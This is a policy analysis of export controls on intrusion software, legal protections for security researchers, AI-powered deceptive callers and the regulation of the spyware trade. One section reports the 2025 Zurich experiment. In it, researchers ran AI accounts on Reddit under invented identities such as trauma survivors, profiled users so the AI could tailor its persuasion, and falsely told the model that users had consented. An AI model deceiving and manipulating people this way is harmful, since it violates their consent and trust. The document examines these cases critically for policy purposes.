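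He also objected to the policy on rootkits and zero-day exploits, because both terms are jargon whose meaning varies with context. A zero-day flaw may be new to the scientific literature, to the software's maker or only to the organisation under attack. Some antivirus products have used the same techniques as rootkits. BIS had replied that it presumed that products with these capabilities were offensive, which did not answer the point about antivirus software.

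The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, had signed an earlier comment by Bratus on the rule. In its own response, EFF (2015) noted that a BIS official had said the rule would not control vulnerability research but would control software for developing zero-day exploits for sale. Researchers use the same software to write academic proofs of concept. The EFF argued that a proof of concept differed from an exploit for sale only in its price tag, so BIS might restrict research without realizing it. The EFF also complained that the proposal went further than Wassenaar required.

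Large companies worried mainly about delay and about their staff abroad. *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* (Lemos, 2015) quotes Cheri McGuire of Symantec, who warned that the company's American researchers could need a licence for "more than a cursory conversation" with colleagues overseas about new flaws. BIS had confirmed that it would make no exception for transfers within a company. Cisco wrote that the rule would "negatively impact—rather than improve—the state of cyber-security".

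FireEye joined Symantec and others in a coalition against the proposal. Both companies also objected to the Wassenaar definition itself. According to Hinck, they argued that it covered legitimate products, such as security software that attaches to other programs and modifies their code.

These companies would have had to apply for the licences, so they had a commercial reason to describe the rule as harmful. The Department of Homeland Security had no such reason, but Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016) reports that Phyllis Schneck, a senior official there, told Congress the proposal conflicted with the government's own cybersecurity work.

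### Privacy International's defence

Privacy International replied that most critics had misread the proposal, whose entries covered the software used to create, deliver and instruct spyware, but not the spyware itself or its exploits. BIS officials told the charity that they did not mean to restrict the research, development or sale of exploits. A researcher would not need a licence to report a flaw, share a malware sample or present an exploit at a conference in Germany.

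The charity also had a strong argument for some form of control. In July 2015, while the comment period was still open, someone leaked internal documents from Hacking Team. The documents showed that the company had customers in some 45 countries, including Azerbaijan, Sudan and Uzbekistan, and had faced no export restrictions before the new controls.

In its formal comment that month, however, Privacy International accepted much of the critics' case. It agreed that some commercial testing tools would need a licence, and that a person who drew up a plan for an exploit would need one to send it to a foreign company, unless the plan was public or otherwise exempt. It asked BIS to restore the mass-market exception and to write the exclusions for research into the rule itself, because it did not regard an FAQ or a telephone call as authoritative. It also proposed requiring a licence only when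 the exporter knew that a government might use the product for surveillance.

The text supports Privacy International on exploits and reports of flaws. Critics who said that the rule would require a licence to send any exploit abroad had overlooked the decision to leave intrusion software off the list. But the text supports the critics on testing products and private technical explanations. BIS stated that the entries included both, and confirmed in the FAQ that private instructions for developing an exploit could need a licence.

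Officials' statements about their intentions were inconsistent, so they do not settle the matter either. BIS told Privacy International that it would not restrict the sale of exploits, yet Wolf named as an intended target Vupen, a company whose business was selling exploits to governments.

Anderson had read the Wassenaar entries as narrow and thought they did not restrict vulnerability research. That reading relied partly on the General Software Note, and BIS proposed to withhold the note's mass-market exemption. It also relied on governments interpreting the technology entry narrowly, and Anderson urged them to issue guidance adopting that interpretation.

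### The British version

Britain applied the same entries from the start of 2015, under European Union law. It kept the mass-market exemption. Officials told Privacy International that they did not require licences for reporting vulnerabilities or for fuzzers, which feed a program random input to find flaws.

The British Export Control Organisation published guidance around September 2015. According to iTnews, the organisation aimed to process most licence applications within 20 days and 99% within 60. The guidance was not legally binding, and Tom Cross of the security company Drawbridge Networks thought it still covered too much. Testing tools that did not qualify as mass-market software needed a licence, even for a transfer within an international company. Cross read the guidance as also requiring a licence for research that explained how to defeat a device's protections and make the device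 carry out outside instructions.

The British guidance indicated that research would probably escape control if the only result it described was starting a calculator. Researchers often start the Windows calculator in a proof of concept because this shows, without doing harm, that they can make the machine run a program of their choice. Cross objected that starting the calculator is itself an example of carrying out outside instructions, and that an attacker could use the same method to start something harmful. The officials had tried to exempt harmless demonstrations, but the definition gave them no technical basis for doing so.

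In January 2016 Vann H. Van Diepen, a State Department official, told Congress that most other Wassenaar members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy" (*Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen*, 2016). His description was too favourable. In July 2015 a British researcher had withheld details of exploits from an academic paper for fear of breaking the Wassenaar rules. That September, Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of getting licences in time. These two cases don't show how common such decisions were, but they show that the control could discourage research even where governments had adopted it with less dispute than in the United States.

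### Functions that attackers and defenders share

The underlying error was to define intrusion software by technical functions that defensive products also perform. Wolf's testimony gives the example of penetration testers, whose tools have to avoid detection, defeat countermeasures, extract data and make programs carry out outside instructions, because a test must show whether a real attacker could do these things. The definition does not take into account that the testers have the target's authorisation.

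Bratus gave examples from outside penetration testing. Cisco had released a tool that exploited a flaw in TeslaCrypt, a program that locks victims' files for ransom. The tool defeated the criminals' protections, extracted the key and recovered the files. BlackICE, an early firewall for personal computers, installed itself by altering the core of Windows so that it would run the firewall's instructions.

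The definition of intrusion software covers much of what professional defenders use, but less than *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) suggests. The paper suggests that ordinary firewalls and antivirus products fall within the definition because they extract data. However, the software must also be designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat countermeasures, and a firewall that only inspects traffic does neither.

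Wassenaar's members prefer to list items that they can specify objectively, so that an exporter or customs officer can classify a product by examining it. This encourages them to define software by its function, which an examiner can see, rather than by authorisation, which depends on the particular sale and use. Privacy International proposed controlling only sales for government surveillance. That would have excluded most defensive work, but officials would have had to investigate the buyer, and the charity admitted that the proposal would be hard to enforce.

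A list entry for deceptive agents could easily repeat the mistake. "Software that converses under a false identity to obtain a password" would cover both ATHR and the software Adaptive Security uses to test a client's own staff. Privacy International's solution would not work well here, because it relied on spyware companies selling almost exclusively to governments. Deceptive agent services also have criminal and corporate buyers, so an entry would need to refer to authorisation by the organisation being tested.

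### Withdrawal and renegotiation

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal in late July 2015, soon after the comment period closed. In a speech that November, *Remarks of Kevin J. Wolf*, Wolf (2015) said the comments had shown an impact "dramatically greater than originally intended". Van Diepen conceded the following January that the first version had "missed the mark", but he still hoped a better US rule could implement the Wassenaar entries unchanged.

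By the end of February 2016 the Obama administration had decided to seek changes to the entries themselves, starting with removing the technology control. Representative Jim Langevin, who had criticised the proposal, welcomed the decision. Alston & Bird's *Administration to Seek to Renegotiate Controversial Cybersecurity Export Control* (2016) quotes him as saying there was "simply no way to interpret the plain language" without covering many important security products. He went further than the criticism of BIS by implying that any national rule that followed the text would cover those products.

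Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker confirmed the decision in a letter to industry groups on 1 March. All 41 members then in the arrangement had to approve any change, and Pritzker warned that she could not predict the outcome (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, 2016). The need for consensus makes it as hard to correct an entry as to add one. Governments that had already put the 2013 text into their own law also had less reason to reopen it.

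The United States added technical experts from the security industry to its delegation, but at the December 2016 meeting it failed to persuade the other 40 members to accept narrower language. Ruohonen and Kimppa call that meeting a partial success because the current list exempts some research. Hinck, however, dates those exemptions to December 2017. The later date fits with a February 2017 letter in which seven members of Congress from both parties were still asking the new Trump administration to renegotiate. The software industry association BSA (2017) welcomed the letter. The United States did not publish a rule putting the revised entries into effect until 2021.

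## Exemptions for security research, and whether they fit research on people

Wassenaar Arrangement members revised the control on intrusion software in December 2017, four years after they adopted it. They kept the disputed definition but narrowed the entries that rely on it. The Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) lists a new exclusion in entry 4.D.4, which covers programs for creating and directing intrusion software, and new notes in the entry on technology.

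The entries on software and equipment also changed. The 2013 text covered software specially designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the revised text refers to "command and control" of it. This answers Bratus's objection about sandboxes, which exchange messages with malicious software but do not command it. His objection about automatic exploit generators remains, because the entries still cover the generation of intrusion software. Hinck and the US government date the new wording to the 2017 meeting, but the arrangement's table of that year's changes does not include it, so the members may have agreed on it a year earlier.

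The exclusion in 4.D.4 covers software that only installs updates, if the system's owner or operator has authorised them. Permission played almost no part in the 2013 text.

The notes on technology matter more for researchers. Technical information about developing intrusion software no longer needs a licence if the exporter shares it for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for resolving it. An exporter therefore has to consider the recipient's job as well as the purpose. Under a further note, each government keeps the right to check that exporters qualify.

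Under the 2015 US proposal, a researcher in Boston would have needed a licence to send a German company private instructions for exploiting a flaw in its factory control system. The 2017 exemption removes that requirement because the company is responsible for fixing the flaw. It would not cover sending the same instructions to a friend at a German university who was merely curious.

### License Exception ACE

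The revised entries took effect in the United States in March 2022, under an interim rule that BIS published the previous October. The rule drew 12 comments, compared with hundreds for the 2015 proposal, probably partly because it included a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). BIS explained in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) that it created ACE to avoid impeding legitimate research and incident response.

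The eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, gives the text in force in August 2026. An exporter can work through it in this order:

1. The exporter establishes whether the item is on the list. Exploits and other intrusion software are not, and neither are scanners that find flaws without exploiting them.
2. The exporter looks up the destination. ACE never covers a few countries under embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. For other countries, the exporter checks Country Group D, whose subgroups reflect concerns about national security, nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles, as well as arms embargoes. China is in Group D and Germany is not.
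3. For a country in Group D, the exporter asks whether the user is a government. If so, ACE generally does not apply. "Government" here includes people acting on a government's behalf, and telecoms companies and airports in which a government owns at least 25% of the voting shares.
4. If the user is private and in a country listed for national security or an arms embargo, the exporter looks at the type of user and the purpose. ACE covers subsidiaries of US companies, banks, insurers and civil health institutions. It covers other private users only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
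5. In every case, the exporter considers how the buyer will use the item. ACE does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will interfere with information or systems "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator of the information system".

If ACE does not apply, the exporter looks for another exception or applies for a licence.

The categories produce some odd results. The definition of a government user excludes favoured users such as banks, so a state-owned bank is not treated as one. A Chinese state bank can therefore receive a tool that a Chinese state airline cannot receive without a licence.

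Country groups also change for reasons unrelated to hacking tools. Until July 2026 the United Arab Emirates was in the Group D subgroups for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles, so ACE did not cover most sales to its government. BIS then removed the country from all of Group D, citing military cooperation against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. An Emirati police force can now buy listed intrusion tools under ACE on the same terms as a German one. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) mentions only briefly that more of ACE now applies.

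DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a law firm commentary, describes ACE as so fact-specific that it helps with only a narrow subset of exports. BIS's shipping data suggest that it helps with more than that. Of 980 shipments in 2020 under older list entries that the rule also affected, only 120 went to countries where ACE restricts private buyers (Federal Register, 2022). The firm has a point about the effort, though, because an exporter may have to find out who the buyer is, who owns it and whom it works for, only to learn that no licence is needed.

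One company objected that exporters would have to check a researcher's government ties before discussing a flaw, which would discourage cooperation across borders. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because a government in Group D could otherwise obtain tools through people acting for it. Other commenters asked what would give an exporter "reason to know" about misuse. BIS referred them to its general guidance on knowing one's customer and declined to write any for this trade, so sellers of hacking tools must vet customers with little specific advice on how to do it.

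In its final rule of May 2022, BIS closed one gap involving tools that contain encryption. Many commercial testing tools do, and US law usually classifies them as encryption products, which have their own licence exception. A seller could have avoided the bar on unauthorised use by adding encryption to a hacking tool, so BIS applied the same bar to hacking tools exported under the encryption exception.

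### A penetration tester's trip

Suppose a penetration tester from Chicago has a client in Shanghai, a privately owned manufacturer that is not one of ACE's favoured users. The tester's software is on the list and contains no encryption. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* discuss a similar case, and whether the tester needs an export licence depends on where the software runs and who receives it.

No export takes place if the tester stays in Chicago and attacks the client's network from a server there. If the tester flies to Shanghai with the software on a laptop, a separate exception for tools of the trade can apply. BIS's *§ 740.9 Temporary imports, exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) (TMP)* requires the tester to keep effective control of the software, to protect it against unauthorised access and normally to bring it back within a year.

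Leaving a copy on the client's network is different, because the manufacturer then receives the software. ACE would cover this only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, and BIS does not consider a general wish to improve the client's security sufficient. A Shanghai bank could keep the copy, as long as the tester had no reason to expect misuse.

After the test, the tester can explain to the manufacturer's security staff how an exploit worked so that they can fix the flaw, since this can count as vulnerability disclosure. But if the manufacturer invites Chinese officials, or consultants who work for them, to a training day, the tester may need a licence to show the staff the same material there.

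An AI caller would be easier to take abroad because it is not on the export control list. Adding it might change little, because customers of a deceptive agent service usually never receive the software. They type instructions into a web page, and the vendor's computers make the calls. BIS states that its regulations cover goods, software and technology but not services, and that running software from an American server is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three earlier BIS opinions to the same effect, although a June 2026 order to an AI company treated remote access to its models as an export.

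### Published software

An exporter can avoid all of these steps by publishing the software. US export rules do not apply to software or technology that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* includes material on a public website. A developer who posts an AI caller's code online therefore needs no licence, even if a criminal group abroad downloads it. But a developer who shares a listed hacking tool only with vetted colleagues abroad may need one.

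The regulation makes two exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under control, and so do computer files that a machine can use directly to produce a firearm or its frame or receiver. A government might follow the firearms exception for openly released deceptive agents, leaving a paper about AI phone fraud uncontrolled but controlling a package that starts making calls once someone enters a list of numbers. The control would be weak, because copies spread after the first posting. It also wouldn't cover anyone who assembled the parts independently, as the researchers who built ViKing did.

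Publication also limits controls on AI models. In January 2025 the Federal Register's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced models, the numerical parameters a model acquires in training. The control applied only to models whose developers kept the weights private, so it did not cover openly released families such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it largely symbolic for this reason. That overstates the case, since the control could still restrict the transfer of private weights abroad, but the essay's point holds for deceptive agents, which do not need the most advanced model.

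The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that a year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The firm considered the framework still legally in effect.

### Hacking law and copyright law

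Export rules govern what researchers send abroad, while hacking law determines whether they may probe someone else's system. In the United States, the main hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of its manual for prosecutors defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use the results mainly to improve the safety of the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or of their users. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money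 from a system's owner does not qualify.

The policy was still in the manual in May 2026, unchanged since its adoption, but it protects researchers less than it seems to. The department states that the policy gives defendants no enforceable rights. *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, adds that the policy does not affect state law or civil suits under the CFAA, so a company that dislikes a researcher's findings can still sue.

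The policy also narrows what counts as hacking. Prosecutors will not treat a lie on a dating profile, a fictional account on a rental website or a pseudonym on a social network as a CFAA crime merely because it breaks the site's terms. This spares many researchers and ordinary users from CFAA charges. It also means that fraud law and the network's own rules generally govern an AI agent that uses an invented identity on a social network.

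Copyright law creates a second risk for researchers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office reviews exemptions every three years. The exemption for good-faith security research from the October 2024 review lasts until October 2027, and its renewal is not guaranteed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of researchers, listed deadlines of 24 August 2026 for renewal petitions and 28 September for comments.

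During the 2024 review, researchers also asked for an exemption to test AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office did not recommend one, but it stated that common techniques for testing AI systems do not violate the ban on bypassing locks, as Alger (2024) reported in Security Magazine. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, welcomed this as protection against reprisals under the DMCA. The statement does not stop a company from closing researchers' accounts for breaking its terms.

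HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, has tried to fill this gap with private promises. According to CyberScoop, its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor is meant to give researchers who study AI systems protection similar to the Justice Department's policy. Such a promise binds only the companies that adopt it, and those companies cannot waive the rights of other people the research affects.

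Portugal went further in December 2025 and changed its criminal law to exempt people who look for vulnerabilities in order to improve security, seek no gain beyond their normal pay and promptly report what they find. *A Safer Future for Security Research* (Woolslayer, 2025) welcomed the change as a sign that governments now see researchers as partners. Researchers may do only what is necessary to detect the flaw, and they must delete the data they obtained within ten days of the repair. They lose protection if they use certain methods, including denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it fails, as well as password theft, phishing and social engineering. The exemption therefore does not cover deceiving people, and anyone who wants to run a deceptive test there needs permission.

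Latvia was consulting on a similar protection in August 2026. *Policy Pulse* criticised the draft because its operative text did not require good faith, which would leave courts to judge researchers only by their actions and the effects of those actions.

British researchers have waited longer for legal protection. The CyberUp Campaign's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) argues that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 unintentionally criminalises vulnerability research and threat intelligence. Computer Weekly traces the campaign for reform back to January 2020. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, committed the government to reform. On 13 May 2026 the government confirmed that a new National Security Bill would include it, according to *Computer Misuse Act reform is finally on the bill* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy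 Steelwise. Steelwise expects the bill to contain a defence for good-faith security work. Until a defence comes into force, the 1990 Act applies to researchers as before.

The legal uncertainty affects what people study. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, examine researchers' experience of legal risk in the United States and Britain, and note that laws that don't separate malicious hacking from good-faith testing can discourage essential work. According to Lawfare, the legal risk researchers mentioned most often was terms of service, followed by the CFAA, the DMCA, defamation, the Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Fraud law would probably rank higher for researchers who deceive people, and none of the exemptions for security research covers it.

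### How people can abuse an exemption

These exemptions separate researchers from criminals by purpose, by person or by conduct, and many of them use more than one test.

Some exemptions depend on purpose, such as the Justice Department's policy and the Wassenaar provisions on vulnerability disclosure. They allow an act for one reason and not for another, which suits dual-use tools. But anyone can claim a good purpose. An extortionist can pose as a researcher when first writing to a company and mention payment only in the second email. Someone who began in good faith can also change their mind after finding something valuable. Investigators usually learn the purpose from what happened afterwards, so a purpose test works better for judging a case in court than for deciding whether to sell someone a tool.

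ACE's list of favoured users exempts them based on who they are. A seller can check whether a buyer is a bank more easily than it can check what the buyer intends. On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that takes the same approach, letting vetted private companies conduct offensive cyber operations against criminal groups abroad. *Policy Pulse* reports that each company must post at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks the rules, and that two officials must approve every operation. The memorandum does not provide for independent researchers. Similarly, in August 2026 OpenAI released a model for offensive security work only to customers who had passed stricter checks. The model completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard version.

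Criminals can get around such an exemption with a front company, a stolen account or a corrupt employee of an approved firm. The exemption also excludes capable people who don't work for an approved firm. The self-taught researchers Wolf described to Congress, for example, would struggle to post a million-dollar bond.

Exemptions by conduct specify what a person may do, as in Portugal's list of forbidden methods and its ten-day limit on keeping data. An inspector can check such rules without guessing at anyone's motives, and an unknown researcher can follow them as well as a large company can. But a criminal could also follow them up to a point, using only permitted methods to map a company's weaknesses, then reporting one minor flaw as cover and selling the rest. Rules that list methods in too much detail also become outdated quickly as new methods appear, while rules that are too general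 are hard to check.

When a company sells a deceptive agent service, the buyer's declared purpose is the least useful of these criteria, because a thief can describe the job as a security test. Identity checks and conduct rules work better, but neither shows whether the employee who receives the call has agreed to it.

### Whose permission counts

ACE's final condition concerns whether the owner, operator or administrator of an information system has authorised what the buyer will do. A government would have difficulty applying that condition unchanged to sales of AI callers.

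The condition allows a sale to a bank that tests its own help desk, because the bank owns the login system and has authorised the attack. The employee who takes the call is not the system's owner, operator or administrator, so the condition would still be met if the caller threatened the employee with dismissal or kept them on the line for an hour. A seller who knew that the BlackFile group planned its calls could not use the exception, because the thieves enter a company's systems without permission.

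The gap is larger for romance-baiting, in which the victim logs into their own bank account and sends money to a fake investment site. The bank's system works as intended, and the user is authorised. The fraud works by deceiving the victim, and no rule about information systems protects against that. An AI agent whose only function was to defraud lonely people could therefore be approved for sale under a test designed for hacking tools.

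A single deceptive call may harm several parties. It could humiliate or expose the employee, or a partner or child who answers a private phone, and it could damage the reputation of a company whose name the tester borrows. US law has an exception for banks that test their own defences against pretexting, but that exception doesn't mean everyone else affected has consented.

Disclosure also suits research on people less well. A researcher who reports a software flaw expects the maker to repair it, after which the report does little harm. Employers can train staff who trusted a false caller, but training does not remove the weakness as a software repair does. A list of people who gave away their passwords therefore remains useful to criminals long after the test, and managers could use it to decide whom to dismiss. An exemption that encouraged testers to share their findings would have to require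 them to leave out the names.

### What research ethics would add

Psychologists have long deceived people in experiments, and their rules focus on protecting the person deceived. The Common Rule, which governs federally supported research on people in the US, normally requires informed consent. An ethics board can waive consent if the study involves no more than minimal risk, the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver, and the waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must give participants the relevant information afterwards (debriefing). The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids deception about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. It requires researchers to explain the deception by the end of data collection and to let participants withdraw their data.

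Commercial testing firms generally fall outside these rules because they check one client's defences rather than produce general knowledge. The rules are still the best available description of what deceivers owe the people they deceive.

A 2025 scandal showed that research on people using deceptive AI can go badly wrong even at a university. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some claimed invented identities, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. In one version of the experiment, a second AI model inferred each person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history so that the first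 could tailor its argument. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that people publicly credited the AI accounts with changing their view several times as often as they credited human commenters.

Neither the users nor the volunteer moderators had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. The researchers argued in defense that AI persuasion is an important danger, that people who knew about the test would have behaved differently, and that a team member had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. The moderators replied that the forum's users had not volunteered as test subjects, and that others had studied AI persuasion without deceiving them. The university warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

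Several security exemptions would have given little ground for objecting to this experiment. The researchers worked for a university, had no criminal purpose and did not break into a computer. US prosecutors would have treated the fictional accounts as a breach of Reddit's terms, and their policy is not to charge such breaches as hacking. The objections concerned consent, the invented trauma and the profiling of individuals, none of which involves an attack on a computer system.

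The experiment also showed that a declaration of consent is weak evidence that people consented. In their instructions to the AI model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. A company that supplies a model or a voice for a deceptive agent service could be misled just as easily if it relied on the customer's word that the targets had agreed.

People can agree to a test in advance without spoiling it. For some brief and harmless experiments, the Common Rule allows researchers to mislead people who have agreed beforehand that they may be misled. A bank could likewise tell its staff to expect test calls at some point during the year, without giving the date or the pretext. Employees who need the job are not entirely free to refuse, so their agreement should count for less than a volunteer's. The bank could partly make up for this by agreeing with staff representatives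 on which pretexts are acceptable and whether the tester may call private phones. Strangers on Reddit have no employer to warn them and no representative with clear authority to agree for them, so an exemption based on advance consent would cover tests of staff and volunteers but not experiments on the public.

Debriefing is the easiest of these duties to turn into a rule for products. Adaptive Security's follow-up emails already debrief employees. The law could require such a message, set a deadline for it and give the employee a right to have the recording deleted. In the Zurich study, a message to the moderators and a public announcement replaced individual debriefing, and some people who had argued with the AI accounts may never have found out.

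Limits on harm are harder to write, because the most upsetting pretexts are often the most realistic. In December 2020 GoDaddy tested its staff with an email that promised a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people fell for it, and the company apologised after complaints that the test was cruel during a pandemic. GoDaddy owned the systems and had authorised the test, so a rule modelled on ACE would not have prohibited it. A security manager could argue that criminals also promise bonuses, and that staff who have met only gentle deceptions are poorly prepared. This supports teaching staff about such pretexts openly, but it does not show that an employer has to deceive them.

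The Common Rule defines minimal risk partly by comparison with the risks of daily life. As fraudulent calls become more common, a deceptive test call therefore seems more ordinary, although it may upset the person who receives it just as much. A fixed list of prohibited practices would be a more stable standard. It might rule out pretexts about a relative in danger, a medical diagnosis or a job loss, along with any attempt to infer an employee's health, religion or politics. An inspector could check a vendor's scripts for these, but an AI caller also improvises, so the vendor would have to test what the caller says and stop calls that go beyond the agreed pretext.

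Someone outside the project also needs the power to block it. Before the experiment, the Zurich team consulted a faculty ethics committee, which advised the researchers to justify their method better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. After the scandal, the university said the committee intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them.

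## Spyware controls after 2013 and the Pall Mall codes of practice

Wolf named Hacking Team, FinFisher and Vupen as targets of the 2013 control. None of them still trades under its old name. Vupen closed in 2015, and its founder opened a similar business, Zerodium, in the United States, where the control was not yet in force. Hacking Team's new owner renamed it Memento Labs in 2019. FinFisher became insolvent in 2022.

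The spyware trade has continued despite these controls. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools or services. In November 2026 Apple warned iPhone users in 99 countries about possible spyware attacks. *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that German members of parliament and officials were among those warned. An Apple warning does not confirm an infection, but the number of countries suggests that demand is still widespread.

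### What happened to the companies

In 2015 the Italian government gave Hacking Team a global licence, which let it sell to dozens of countries without seeking approval for each sale. In 2016, after the company's documents leaked, the government revoked that licence and required separate approval for every sale outside the European Union. The tighter restriction came from this licensing decision, since the control list entry had not changed. The revocation made sales harder but did not end the business. In October 2025 the security company Kaspersky reported finding Dante, a new spyware product from Hacking Team's successor, Memento Labs.

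FinFisher's managers allegedly ignored the control. The German government said it had licensed no exports of the company's FinSpy spyware since 2015, but in 2017 FinSpy appeared on a fake website aimed at supporters of an opposition march in Turkey. Four campaigning and media organisations filed a criminal complaint in 2019, and investigators searched the company's premises the next year. FinFisher became insolvent during the investigation. In 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with selling the spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence.

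Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, moved from Cyprus to Greece after its founder, Tal Dilian, showed a journalist a van full of surveillance equipment in 2019 and the police opened an investigation. The Greek government later admitted that it had licensed the export of Predator to Madagascar. Intellexa remained subject to the same rule after the move because Cyprus and Greece both belong to the EU and apply the same control list.

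### Failures of the rule and failures of enforcement

In FinFisher's case the rule was adequate but enforcement was slow. The control covered the product and Turkey was outside the EU, so selling it there without a licence was an offence. But campaigners had to bring the evidence, and the charges came about eight years after the control took effect. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives one reason for such delays. Companies can send software abroad electronically, and smaller states may lack the skills, such as digital forensics, that licensing authorities need to detect it.

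The Greek licence for Madagascar is a different kind of failure, because the exporter apparently applied for permission and the government granted it. Bromley and Maletta note that the available guidelines on assessing export risks do not explicitly cover the human rights risks of spyware. A government could therefore follow the guidelines correctly and still approve a sale to a state that spies on its critics.

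Other failures lie in the rule itself. In *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, a summary of her paper for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, Korzak (2025) found that the Wassenaar entries cover only a small part of the spyware market. Israel, a non-member with a large spyware industry, generally follows the Wassenaar lists, but Korzak describes its controls on intrusion software as less stringent than the 2013 text. Companies can also avoid a licence requirement by moving their offices, which some observers call "jurisdictional arbitrage".

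Export controls also do nothing about a government that buys spyware from abroad and uses it at home. In 2021 the Pegasus Project, an investigation by journalists, revealed that several EU governments had apparently used products from the Israeli company NSO Group. A European Parliament committee concluded in 2023 that some of these governments had broken EU law. The EU's export rules could not have stopped an Israeli company from selling to them. The rules are also looser on sales between member states, and Bromley and Maletta recommend moving more surveillance tools to the part of the EU control list that subjects such sales to closer oversight.

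Bromley and Maletta also want the EU to examine whether companies offer spyware as an online service and how member states regulate this. The gap matters for deceptive agents because most are already offered as online services.

Bromley and Maletta credit export controls and sanctions with "significant results", including records of who exports what and the ability to prosecute, while Korzak calls the effect of the Wassenaar controls inherently limited. The cases above support both assessments. Export controls gave the Munich prosecutors a crime to charge and let Italy restrict Hacking Team, but they did not keep Predator out of Madagascar. Nobody knows whether they reduced the total trade, because nobody can observe how much spyware companies would have sold without them. Licence data would help, and both assessments ask governments to release more of it. Even complete data would miss sales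 for which nobody applied for a licence, such as FinFisher's alleged one.

Korzak also stresses the years lost to disagreement between the United States and the EU. The EU, which had applied the 2013 entries promptly, strengthened its export regulation in 2021, with human rights as a prominent concern. In the United States, concern for cybersecurity research overshadowed the human rights argument for several years. A badly drafted definition therefore inconvenienced penetration testers and also delayed action against the companies that the control was meant for.

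### Sanctions and visa bans

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware, on its Entity List. American exporters need a licence to send a listed company goods, software or technology covered by the export rules. Unlike the 2013 control, which restricts what spyware companies sell, the listing restricts what NSO can buy from American suppliers. It also required no definition of spyware, so it did not burden researchers who use similar tools. Within weeks the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on its debts of roughly $500 million.

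In 2023 the Commerce Department added four Intellexa companies, registered in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia, to its Entity List. In February 2024 the State Department announced visa restrictions on people involved in misusing spyware, and by April it had applied them to 13 people. In March the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and others, freezing any assets they had in the United States and forbidding Americans to deal with them.

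Governments can quickly impose measures against named companies and people, and these can still apply when an owner moves to another country. They become outdated when the owner sets up a new company or sells through someone else. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes brokers and resellers as essential to the trade in offensive hacking tools, and their secrecy as a gap in current policy. Sanctions also did not stop Intellexa. In December 2025, 21 months after the Treasury sanctioned the company, Google's security researchers reported that it was still using previously unknown software flaws to infect phones.

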